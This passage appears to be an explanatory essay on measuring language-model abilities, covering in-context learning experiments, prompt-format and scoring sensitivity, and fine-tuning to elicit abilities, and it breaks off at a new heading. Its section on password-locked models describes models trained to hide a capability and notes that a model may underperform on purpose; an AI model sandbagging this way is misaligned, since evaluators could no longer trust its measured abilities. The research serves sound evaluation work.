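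Webson and Pavlick argue that a person would do worse with a misleading instruction, so the models can't be using instructions as people do. But a person given 16 answered questions that all contradict the instruction might well ignore it. The zero-shot results avoid this objection because the model has only the instruction to go on. In that setting, most models, including GPT-3, did only marginally better than chance with any template. The exceptions were the T0 models, whose developers had trained them on hundreds of written prompts. The T0 model with the most such training was the only one to respond differently to every category of template, and even it did surprisingly well with some of the absurd ones. A good score after a clear instruction is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the instruction, unless the tester has also tried a wrong one.

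### When the correct labels matter

Junyeob Kim, Kang Min Yoo and others soon replied to Min and colleagues in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022). When they flipped the labels, which is the more sensitive of the two tests, classification scores fell substantially. Min and colleagues acknowledged this result in a later version of their paper.

Min and colleagues had drawn their examples at random. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, instead picked the 16 examples closest in meaning to each test question, and this beat every other method they tried. With these examples, random labels lowered the score markedly on almost every dataset they checked, probably because the label of a similar example is worth copying. For instance, the label of "I loved every scene" is a good guess for "I loved every minute".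 A model that copies labels this way uses the pairing between examples and labels, but it can do so without working out a general rule.

Pan and colleagues found that model size explains much of the disagreement. They compared correct, random and arbitrary labels on 16 classification datasets, using models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Models learn in training to associate even the label "0" with "negative", so they randomly reassigned numbers to classes for every prompt. They also removed all wording that hinted at the task.

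With random labels, accuracy was roughly the same for all model sizes and all numbers of examples. With eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points better than guessing. With arbitrary labels, small models did about as badly however many examples they had, while large ones improved steadily with more. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the largest OPT (a family of models from Meta) did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. Recognition therefore appears in small models and improves little with size or more examples, whereas learning needs a large model and benefits from more examples. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models of 13 billion weights or fewer, which learn little from the examples.

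Wei and others (2023), working mainly with commercial models, also found that larger models can follow altered labels, including flipped ones. According to Pan and colleagues, the same study found that training a model to follow instructions strengthens its existing associations more than its ability to learn new ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities during pretraining and found that they competed, and that models in which they competed more did worse at in-context learning.

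A model that uses every label could also produce the random-label results. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, treat pretraining text as a mixture of many hidden tasks and prove that, under mild assumptions, a few examples are enough to pick out the right one. Suppose a model assigns probability to only two tasks, ordinary sentiment labelling and its reverse, with starting odds of 999 to 1 for the ordinary task. Under either task, an example has that task's expected label 90% of the time. (These figures are invented too.) Each ordinary label then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each reversed label divides them by 9.

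In the random column of the table above, two labels are right and two are wrong, so they cancel and the odds stay at 999 to 1. In the flipped column, all four are reversed and the odds become

999 / 9⁴ = 999 / 6,561 ≈ 0.15

which favours the reversed task by about 6.6 to 1. The model would ignore random labels and obey flipped ones, although it treats each label in exactly the same way. A small drop under random labels therefore does not show that a model disregards the labels. It is the prompts with only wrong labels that show this, at least for the models that kept nearly all their gain, unless those models started from far more lopsided odds.

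The same calculation makes flipped labels a less conclusive test of learning. A model that answers "negative" to "I loved every minute" may only have recognised two familiar tasks, classifying sentiment and saying the opposite. Arbitrary labels have a similar weakness, because the model has to find out that 7 stands for favourable reviews but can already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

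### Rules the model has not met before

To get round this, a tester needs a rule that the model is unlikely to know. nostalgebraist's proposal of 2020, to invent new arithmetics, was a test of this kind, and *MatheMagic* (2025) comes close to it. It uses mathematical problems with altered rules, and the model has to infer the alteration from solved examples alone. Here are the average scores, in per cent, for four versions of the Qwen2.5 model:

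| Model | No example | 8 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| 1.5 billion, trained further on mathematics | 19.7 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| 7 billion weights | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 |
| 7 billion, trained further on mathematics | 19.6 | 25.3 | 20.4 |

Without examples a model has no information about the altered rule, so the scores of 17% to 20% come from questions it can get right some other way. The general 7-billion model gained almost 16 points from 64 examples. Learning the answer format probably explains little of that gain, because it would also have helped the small models, which hardly improved. The gain is fairly good evidence of task learning, though the model still got nearly two thirds of the questions wrong. The 7-billion model with extra mathematical training gained less and then lost almost all of it. Perhaps the extra training made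 ordinary arithmetic harder to override, in line with what Wei and others found for instruction training.

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, ran a much larger study, with 1.89 million predictions for each of four models, among them GPT-4o. He used nine formal tasks with strings, mazes and lists of operations, and wrote them in symbols with as little ordinary language as possible. Eight of the nine were yes-or-no questions, so that guessing earns 50%. He deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items to catch memorised answers, which puts the ceiling for a model that has learned the task at about 95%. These are the average scores of the four models with the best prompt for each task, next to the best of three conventional learning programs:

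| Task | Language models | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 87 |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 95 |
| Does a vending machine's final balance add up? | 81 | 84 |
| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73 | 72 |
| Is the first half the second half reversed? | 61 | 72 |

The comparison is uneven, since the conventional programs had 2,000 training examples and the prompts contained at most 100. The language models usually did best with 50 or 100 examples, far more than most few-shot prompts include. With only two examples and no instruction, they averaged around 20% on most tasks, well below guessing, because many outputs were in the wrong format and counted as errors. Part of the improvement with more examples must therefore come from learning the answer format. De Wynter also replaced the instructions with random words. Scores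 began low, but with enough examples they came close to the scores with proper instructions, much as Webson and Pavlick had found.

He concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but not a robust form of it, mainly because accuracy fell when the test items came from a different distribution than the examples, for instance from mazes of another size. The fall was steepest for prompts that asked for written steps. This is a demanding standard, since the usual definition in learning theory lets training and test items come from the same distribution. In his own experiments, the conventional programs also got worse on shifted items in every task except counting zeros, and programs such as decision trees are still considered to learn from their data. His results do support a limit on how far a score carries over, because a model that has picked up a rule from a prompt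 may apply it only to items like those in the prompt. His study left out reasoning models, which he expects to do better, and the four models he used are now old.

Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, also reach an intermediate conclusion, that in-context learning goes beyond memory of the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

### What happens inside the model

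All these experiments change the prompt and record the answers. Other researchers have looked for the parts of the model that process the examples. Olsson and others (2022) described induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy information from the tokens that followed them. If "Sentiment:" stands before every label in a prompt, an induction head at the final colon attends to the labels after the earlier colons and copies information about "positive" and "negative" to that position.

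Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) showed that a single activation can carry much of what the examples contribute. They gave a model a few-shot prompt for a task such as finding antonyms and recorded the activation, called a task vector, in a middle layer at the last token before the answer. The prompt had a dummy word in place of the test word, so the task vector could not contain the answer. They then gave the model a new word without any examples and replaced the activation at the same layer and position with the task vector. With this change, the model could do the task. Todd and others (2024) obtained a similar "function vector" by combining the outputs of several attention heads.

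Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied when task vectors form, mainly in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors recorded after more examples restored more accuracy, so the vectors accumulate evidence from the examples. On the other two, which involved counting the colours or the fruits in a short list, the models improved substantially with more examples. But a vector recorded after 32 examples recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy, so a single activation did not contain all that the models had gained.

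The vectors also formed only at certain tokens. An activation from the colon just before an answer transferred the task to a new prompt, while activations from the other layout tokens, such as the "Q" that opens each question, transferred almost nothing on most tasks. Yet once the prompt had shown one full example, a simple probe could identify the task from nearly all of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary between the tasks made this easier, but the probe still did well on tasks that shared a vocabulary. The model thus encodes the task almost everywhere in the prompt, but only a few activations are enough to make it do the task.

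Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads responsible for task recognition and task learning, mostly in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. They gave every head two scores. The recognition score measures how much of the head's output lies in directions that affect the logits of the possible labels. The learning score measures how far that part of the output favours the right label over the wrong ones. They then switched off the top 3% of heads on each score.

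Switching off the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were possible labels from almost 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, the model still mostly answered with one of the labels, but its accuracy dropped by about 30%. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that there was no mapping to learn, switching off the learning heads made hardly any difference. Induction heads overlapped strongly with the recognition heads and seem to help mainly by narrowing the model's output to the possible answers.

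Yang and colleagues use "recognition" more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do. It covers finding the set of labels, and choosing the right one counts as learning. A head that used only the model's existing knowledge of sentiment would favour the right label and so qualify as a learning head. The learning heads do attend strongly to the test question, while the recognition heads attend more to the examples' labels. Yang and colleagues have one good piece of evidence that the learning heads also carry a mapping from the prompt. Switching these heads off did about as much damage when arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1 replaced the labels as it did with the original labels.

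They also did the reverse, adding the outputs of these heads to prompts without examples. In classification, the recognition heads' output raised accuracy to the few-shot level. This is consistent with Min and colleagues' view that zero-shot scores are often poor because the model lacks information about which answers are possible. The learning heads' output helped more when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of answers.

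### Reading a few-shot score

The prompting claim does not depend on whether a few-shot score comes from recognition or learning. Evidence of recognition strengthens the claim that the ability was in the weights before the prompt. The claim that the model can pick up new tasks from a few examples needs evidence of learning, which a high score on a familiar task does not provide.

A tester can often get some evidence of what the examples contribute by keeping a prompt's inputs and answers but pairing them differently. For GPT-3's additions, this would mean swapping the totals among the fifty sums, preferably between sums of similar size so that the wrong totals look plausible. If the score stayed about the same, the examples had done little more than identify the task and the format. A sharp drop would be harder to interpret. GPT-3 might have been learning from the correct totals, or the wrong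 ones might have indicated some task other than addition, as the flipped labels did in the calculation with two tasks.

Examples may also just shift the cut-off between two answers, which a tester can check by comparing the AUC with and without them.

A low few-shot score must also be interpreted with the same care, even when every example is correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 examples of sentiment classification and replaced some with edited versions. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say...", and its label was correctly changed from positive to negative. The models did worse on ordinary reviews as the number of edited examples in the prompt increased, sometimes worse than with no examples. The effect was strongest in smaller models.

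Qiu and colleagues think the models treated the reversal as part of the rule and applied it where it did not belong. If so, these models were learning from their examples, and this made them less accurate.

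## Measuring how much a score depends on wording and scoring

A model's score also depends on how the tester words the instruction, which character separates the examples, and which outputs the scoring program accepts as correct. These choices have little to do with the ability being tested, and testers often make each one once and report a single number. Before using that number as evidence about the model, we need to know how much other reasonable choices would have changed it.

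### From one score to a measurement

A tester can find this out in four steps:

1. Before seeing any results, write about a dozen prompts that ask for the same thing and that a reasonable person might use.
2. Fix the rule that decides which outputs count as correct, including what happens to an output that the scoring program cannot read. Check the rule by hand on some outputs from every prompt.
3. Split the questions into two parts. Use the first part to choose the best prompt, and keep the second for the test.
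4. Run every prompt on the test questions. Report the mean score, how much the scores vary, and the score of the prompt chosen in step 3.

The mean score across prompts estimates what someone would get with an arbitrary prompt. The best prompt's score is relevant to the prompting claim. The variation across prompts shows how misleading a single prompt's score could have been.

Step 3 guards against an error that is easy to make. Suppose that a model gets 60% of questions right in the long run with each of six prompts, so the choice of prompt makes no real difference. A tester tries all six on 100 questions and then on 100 new ones. (The figures are invented.)

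| Prompt | First 100 questions | New 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 63 |
| B | 62 | 58 |
| C | 66 | 59 |
| D | 54 | 61 |
| E | 60 | 56 |
| F | 61 | 63 |

Prompt C scores highest, at 66%, but gets only 59% on the new questions. A score from 100 questions has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or about 5 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of six scores is on average 1.27 standard errors above the true value of 60%, at about 66%. The highest of 30 would be about 70%. With 1,000 questions, choosing the best of six prompts would inflate the score by only 2 points. The inflation is also smaller when the prompts mostly fail on the same questions.

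In the first column, the highest and lowest prompt scores differ by 12 points, although the prompts are equally good. A tester therefore has to compare the measured spread with the spread that chance alone would produce. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Prompts chosen with extra examples

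Choosing the prompt on separate questions removes the inflation, but it weakens any claim that the model needs only a few examples, because the separate questions also have known answers and there may be hundreds of them. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this "tuned" few-shot learning and include the original GPT-3 experiments in it. They asked how well a tester could choose a prompt using only the few examples it contains.

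Their main test used facts such as Dante's birthplace, grouped into 41 relations, with about 12 prompts and five examples for each relation. They tried two methods of choosing a prompt. Cross-validation hides each example in turn and measures the probability the model gives the correct answer after seeing the other four. The second method, based on minimum description length, measures the probability the model gives each correct answer after seeing only the earlier examples.

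Across nine models, both methods chose prompts that scored 5 to 7 points below the best one, closing only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for a random choice. For most of the smaller models, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt about 56% of the time. Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompt by its score on the same questions they report. If so, some of the gap is due to the inflation described above.

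They conclude that earlier work had significantly overestimated what models can do with only a few examples. This criticism weakens claims about learning from a prompt much more than it weakens the prompting claim, because the extra examples only help the tester find a prompt and do not change the model's weights.

### Formats, order and separators

The best-known measurements of how much a prompt's format matters come from FormatSpread, a program Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) used in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. The program starts from a format such as "Passage: (text) || Answer: (text)" and changes the capitalization, separators, spacing and numbering of options, but not the words. The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

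Running every format on every question would take too much computation, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling, which tracks an estimate of each format's accuracy and how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it randomly draws a plausible accuracy for each format and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions. Most of the questions therefore go to promising formats. FormatSpread uses half its evaluations to find the best format and the other half to find the worst.

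Sclar and colleagues sampled 10 formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. With GPT-3.5 and 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. Chance could explain a few points of a typical spread, but far fewer than 76. More examples, larger models and instruction training did not remove the effect.

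A comparison can be unfair even when every model is given the same format, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other model led by at least 2 points with a different format about 14% of the time. In three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

The order of the examples can matter as much as the format. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that reordering the same examples could move a result from near the state of the art to near random guessing. A good order for one model was not necessarily good for another. Because choosing the order with extra labelled questions would break the few-shot rules, they had the model write its own unlabelled test questions and chose an order based on its predictions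 on them. *Order Matters* (2025) confirms that order has a large effect and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

Changing the single character that separates examples in a prompt can change a score. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 such characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Scores varied by 18 to 29 points in three small models and by 16 in Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its mean was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The 46-point range therefore depends heavily on one bad character, so testers should report the standard deviation as well as the extremes.

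Su and colleagues also added a line to the prompt that told the model which character separated the examples. On a test of everyday knowledge, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's average from 52.2% to 77.8%. The added line contains no everyday knowledge, so many of the model's errors must have come from trouble with the layout of the prompt.

### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional scoring method took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. For most open questions, a program extracted the answer and compared it with the correct one. Hua and colleagues then had the models write replies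 freely and used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's conventional score ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge. That must be a misprint, because 12 scores so far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.)

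The ranking of the models also became more stable across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The correlation rose less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 0.15 to 0.50. On mathematics problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

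In the multiple-choice tests, though, Hua and colleagues changed how the model gave its answer as well as how the answer was scored. One template told the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that obeys will start with "I", so the probabilities of the bare letters at that point may be poor evidence of its answer. With the judge, the model could finish its sentence. The conventional method was poor at both eliciting the answer and grading it.

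FormatSpread's main results also rest on the probabilities of the options, so they may contain the same artefact. Hua and colleagues found that using the judge reduced the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 14.1 points to 1.8. This model is from the same family as Sclar and colleagues' most sensitive one. But Sclar and colleagues' prompts contained at least one solved example, which showed the model how to begin its answer, so how much of their 76 points the artefact explains is unclear.

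Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They mostly changed the questions themselves, by adding typos, dropping small words, padding the text with spaces or quotation marks, adding context such as a persona, or paraphrasing. The table gives the drop in points under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks with no examples in the prompt:

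| Model | Damaged words or spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones. The first column supports this for the two commercial models they tested, both since superseded, but the second column does not. They also report that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, although that figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores.

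The two studies mostly measure different things. Hua and colleagues reworded the text around an intact question, which is the kind of choice a tester has to make. In *Brittlebench*, the typo program gives every word an even chance of being damaged, and no tester would write such a prompt on purpose. Human annotators and a model judge found nearly all the altered questions still answerable, but an answerable question can still be harder to read. The score drops in *Brittlebench* show how well a model copes with careless input, which matters to users, but they give little evidence of whether a clean benchmark score is reliable.

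The studies overlap most on paraphrasing, and their results there largely agree. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and all the open models by little more than a point at most. The exception is GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning.

### Unreadable answers

The scoring in *Brittlebench* could also produce the kind of artefact that Hua and colleagues describe, because it counted only answers inside a special tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included examples and the text was in quotation marks. Guessing would score at least 20% on most of these questions, so many of the model's outputs probably had no answer that the scoring method could extract.

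Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured this problem directly. He tested four models on seven tasks with five "wrappers", which ask for the answer in different forms, such as plain text or JSON, a format for structured data. For each model and task he recorded two ranges across the wrappers. The Format Sensitivity Index is the range of accuracy, and the Parseability Sensitivity Index is the range of the share of outputs from which the program could extract an answer. These are the averages in points:

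| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

With a wrapper that required JSON and nothing else, Phi-4 put a code-block marker in front of its answer 85.3% of the time. Because the program could read only 2.8% of its outputs, Phi-4's accuracy of 0.7% doesn't show that it knows almost nothing.

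A simple identity separates the two causes of a low score when unreadable outputs count as wrong:

accuracy = share of readable outputs × accuracy among readable outputs

Some correlation between accuracy and readability is therefore guaranteed, so Mehta's figure of 0.825 is weaker evidence than it seems. The result for Qwen-2.5-72B is better evidence. The program could read nearly all of that model's outputs with every wrapper, and the model's accuracy varied by only 2.4 points, some of which may be chance. Mehta's study is limited because the four models are old and fairly small, and because each output could have only 24 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning when a wrapper asked for it before the answer.

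These results support Hua and colleagues for prompts that change the form of the answer. They do not explain the drops caused by damaged words, because Mehta left the questions intact. In a further analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 in *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues excluded every question for which they could not extract an answer. Typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered the model's accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%, and lowered it by 2.4 points when the model reasoned in writing first. So some of the sensitivity is in the model, but it amounts to only a few points for this kind of damage.

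### Stable scores from unstable answers

A model's total score can stay the same across wordings while its answers to individual questions change. Suppose two models each score 50% with every wording. One always gets the same half of the questions right. The other gets each question right with only half of the wordings, and which half differs from question to question. Both models' scores have zero spread across wordings, but you could describe only the first model's ability by listing the questions it can answer.

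*Brittlebench* includes a measure that tells them apart. If q is the share of wordings with which a model gets a particular question right, the variance of its right and wrong answers has two parts:

total variance = variance of q across questions + average of q(1 − q)

For the first model, q is always 0 or 1, so the second part is zero. For the second model, q is always 0.5, so the first part is zero and all the variance comes from the wording. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the second part made up roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and could not separate wording effects from random variation between runs. Harsher changes to the questions would also raise the figures.

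Hua and colleagues' data show the same instability, even with generous scoring. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. On GPQA Diamond, this was true of only 52%, so for nearly half of the questions, whether the answer was right depended on the template. The total scores remained stable because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

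*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular example, and a single template was rarely the best or worst for all examples. A prompt that is good for a benchmark is therefore not necessarily good for every question in it. To test whether a model knows a particular fact, a tester needs several wordings of the question, even if the benchmark score hardly varies between wordings.

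## Testing an ability with further training or longer reasoning

When every reasonable prompt has failed, a tester can train the model on the task, let it write out its reasoning, or reward it for right answers. These methods are stronger than prompting, but their results are harder to interpret because a method that can bring out a hidden ability may also teach a new one.

### The Word-in-Context test

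One of GPT-3's weakest results in 2020 was on the Word-in-Context test (WiC), which asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Half the answers are yes, so guessing scores about 50%. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 solved examples in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues found no phrasing of the task on which it did well. BERT-Large, a Google model with about 1/500 as many weights, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning.

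Brown and colleagues suggested that reading direction might be the cause. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so its activations for a word in the first sentence contain nothing about the second sentence. In BERT, the activations for every token can depend on the text on both sides of it. But the two models also differed in how they were given examples of the task. Fine-tuning had adjusted BERT-Large's weights on thousands of examples, while GPT-3 had only 32 in its prompt.

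Later experiments filled in the missing combinations. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, trained several small models of both kinds on WiC. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports prompted scores for a left-to-right model three times the size of GPT-3, and *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022) gives fine-tuned scores for one with 8 billion weights (here called FCM). The table shows percentages on WiC's 638 development questions, where a guesser's score has a standard error of about 2 points:

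| Model | Weights | Reads | Solved examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | left to right | 32, in the prompt | 55.3 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | left to right | a few, in the prompt | 58.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.2 billion | both ways | 32, in training | 56.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.3 billion | left to right | thousands, in training | 65.2 to 70.4 |
| BERT-Large | 0.3 billion | both ways | thousands, in training | 70.5 to 74.9 |
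| FCM | 8 billion | left to right | thousands, in training | 76.2 |
| T5 | 11 billion | both ways | thousands, in training | 77.3 |

The scores follow the amount of training much more closely than whether a model reads text in one direction or both. ALBERT reads in both directions, but it scored about the same as GPT-3 after training on 32 examples. After training on thousands of examples, the much smaller GPT-2 medium beat GPT-3 by 10 to 15 points, and FCM came within about a point of T5.

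Direction may still matter a little in small models. With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT-Large beat GPT-2 medium 74.9% to 65.2%. When Liu and colleagues put a hand-written prompt around the sentences and then fine-tuned, the two models scored 70.5% and 70.4%. Their own method, P-tuning, replaces the prompt's words with adjustable vectors that need not correspond to real words. With this method the models scored 72.7% and 69.4%, although on this test Liu and colleagues also adjusted the models' weights. With P-tuning, GPT-2 medium clearly trailed BERT-Large on only two of seven tasks, WiC and a test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

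(The Megatron-Turing paper also lists a zero-shot score for GPT-3 of exactly 0%, copied from the GPT-3 paper. To get every yes-or-no question wrong, a model would need to know the answers, so this figure almost certainly comes from the scoring.)

The fine-tuned scores show that a left-to-right model can do WiC, but not that GPT-3 already could, since the other models may have learned the task from thousands of examples. *MirrorWiC* (2021) reports better evidence that models had the knowledge before fine-tuning. Its fine-tuning made BERT-type models considerably better at distinguishing word senses without any labels for which uses of a word share a meaning, so the training can hardly have taught them the answers.

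Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, propose instead that WiC is difficult because the question doesn't specify how finely to divide a word's meanings. A model may count a social club and an administrative body called a club as two senses where the annotators saw one. To limit the influence of memorised answers, Zhou and colleagues wrote new questions of the same kind and gave them to six open models. Llama 3, a left-to-right model with 70 billion weights, got 75.1% right with a plain prompt and 80.4% when the prompt listed the word's possible senses. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the list also gives the model information about the word, so it may help for more than one reason. But their human evaluators found that many apparent errors reflected ambiguous labels.

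Reading direction is therefore no longer a plausible explanation of GPT-3's failure. GPT-3 may have lacked the ability, or it may have divided word senses differently from the annotators, and the later scores cannot show which.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

To test whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, researchers need a model known to have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of questions, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability. For example, a prompt that tests French translation may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French dictionary.

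Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take a capable model, such as a DeepSeek programming model with 7 billion weights, and train a version of it that does the task as well as possible.
2. Train a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B with 1 billion weights, to imitate that version's answers. The weak model then attempts the task but does it badly.
3. Train the original capable model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate the weak model's answers when it doesn't.
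4. Fine-tune this locked model on a few good answers without the password, and test it on new problems, also without the password.

The score with the password shows how much there is to recover, which a tester of an ordinary model never knows.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried this with programming, competition mathematics, explanations of bugs in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, training on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred answers, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a page of working. For bug explanations, the score rose quickly but never reached the level the model achieved with the password.

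Training also restored abilities that the training problems didn't cover. Training on one field of mathematics restored ability in the others, and when a model had separate passwords for programming and mathematics, training on one subject also restored ability in the other. These tests used 512 good answers, but 512 mathematics solutions could hardly have taught a model to program.

Fine-tuning was much less reliable without good answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, the scores rose above Llama-7B's own but often stayed far below the score with the password, however many answers they used. They also tried rewarding right answers. In one version, they had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in programming and bug explanation. In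 mathematics, a model locked to imitate Pythia-1B was right so rarely that there was little to reward, and a model locked to produce fixed random output recovered none of its ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds what people can demonstrate, which is also when testers of very capable models would most need it. A model may also underperform on purpose, which makes a failed test even weaker evidence that it lacks an ability.

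Natural obstacles may also be harder to remove than these locks. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the hidden skill and the lock into the models shortly before trying to recover the skill, so both may have been easy to reach. In a small experiment with simple functions, they trained some models with the lock from the start. Those models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples.

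### Telling elicitation from teaching

An experimenter knows that a password-locked model had the ability before the fine-tuning, but needs controls to find out whether any other model did.

The simplest way to avoid teaching a model the ability being tested is to keep the training set small. Thirty-two yes-or-no labels contain at most 32 bits of information, which can show a model what kind of answer to give but cannot specify the senses of a thousand words. Measuring the score after 1, 4, 16 and 64 examples also helps. A jump after the first few examples followed by a plateau suggests that training elicited an existing ability, whereas a steady climb over thousands suggests that it taught a new one. The number of examples needed is not a fully reliable guide, because the models in the MMLU result needed hundreds to recover a skill they certainly had.

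A tester can also train on data that cannot contain the skill. If training on history questions raises a model's chemistry score, the training didn't supply the chemistry. As an extreme version of this check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on the weak model's own poor answers, and correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. If the score doesn't rise, however, the model may still have the skill. Training on a subject that the lock had never covered was not very effective at restoring performance in the locked subjects, even though the models still had the ability.

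The other control is a comparison model that lacks the skill and receives the same training. In an invented example, training raises the tested model's score from 20% to 75%, and that of a comparison model of the same size from 20% to 32%. About 12 points of the tested model's gain can then be attributed to what the examples teach, including the answer format. The other 43 points depend on something the tested model already had. That might be the skill itself or just a greater ability to learn such skills, so it's best to choose a comparison model that learns other new tasks as fast as the tested model does.

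The password experiments contain a rough comparison of this sort. In step 2, Pythia-1B was trained on good answers to about 380 programming problems and still programmed poorly, while the locked model often needed only one good answer. But Pythia-1B is much smaller, so it might have learned less from any data.

A test still needs controls when the model's weights are left unchanged. Liu and colleagues also tested how many facts models could recall, such as where Dante was born, and here P-tuning adjusted only the vectors in the prompt. The largest GPT-2 went from 22.8% with hand-written prompts to 54.4%. They took results like this as strong evidence that models know far more facts than people had believed. But they had adjusted the vectors on other facts of the same kinds, so the vectors could have learned which answers are common, such as big cities for birthplaces. A tester could check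 this by adjusting prompt vectors in the same way for a model with random weights, whose score could come only from the training facts.

### What written reasoning adds

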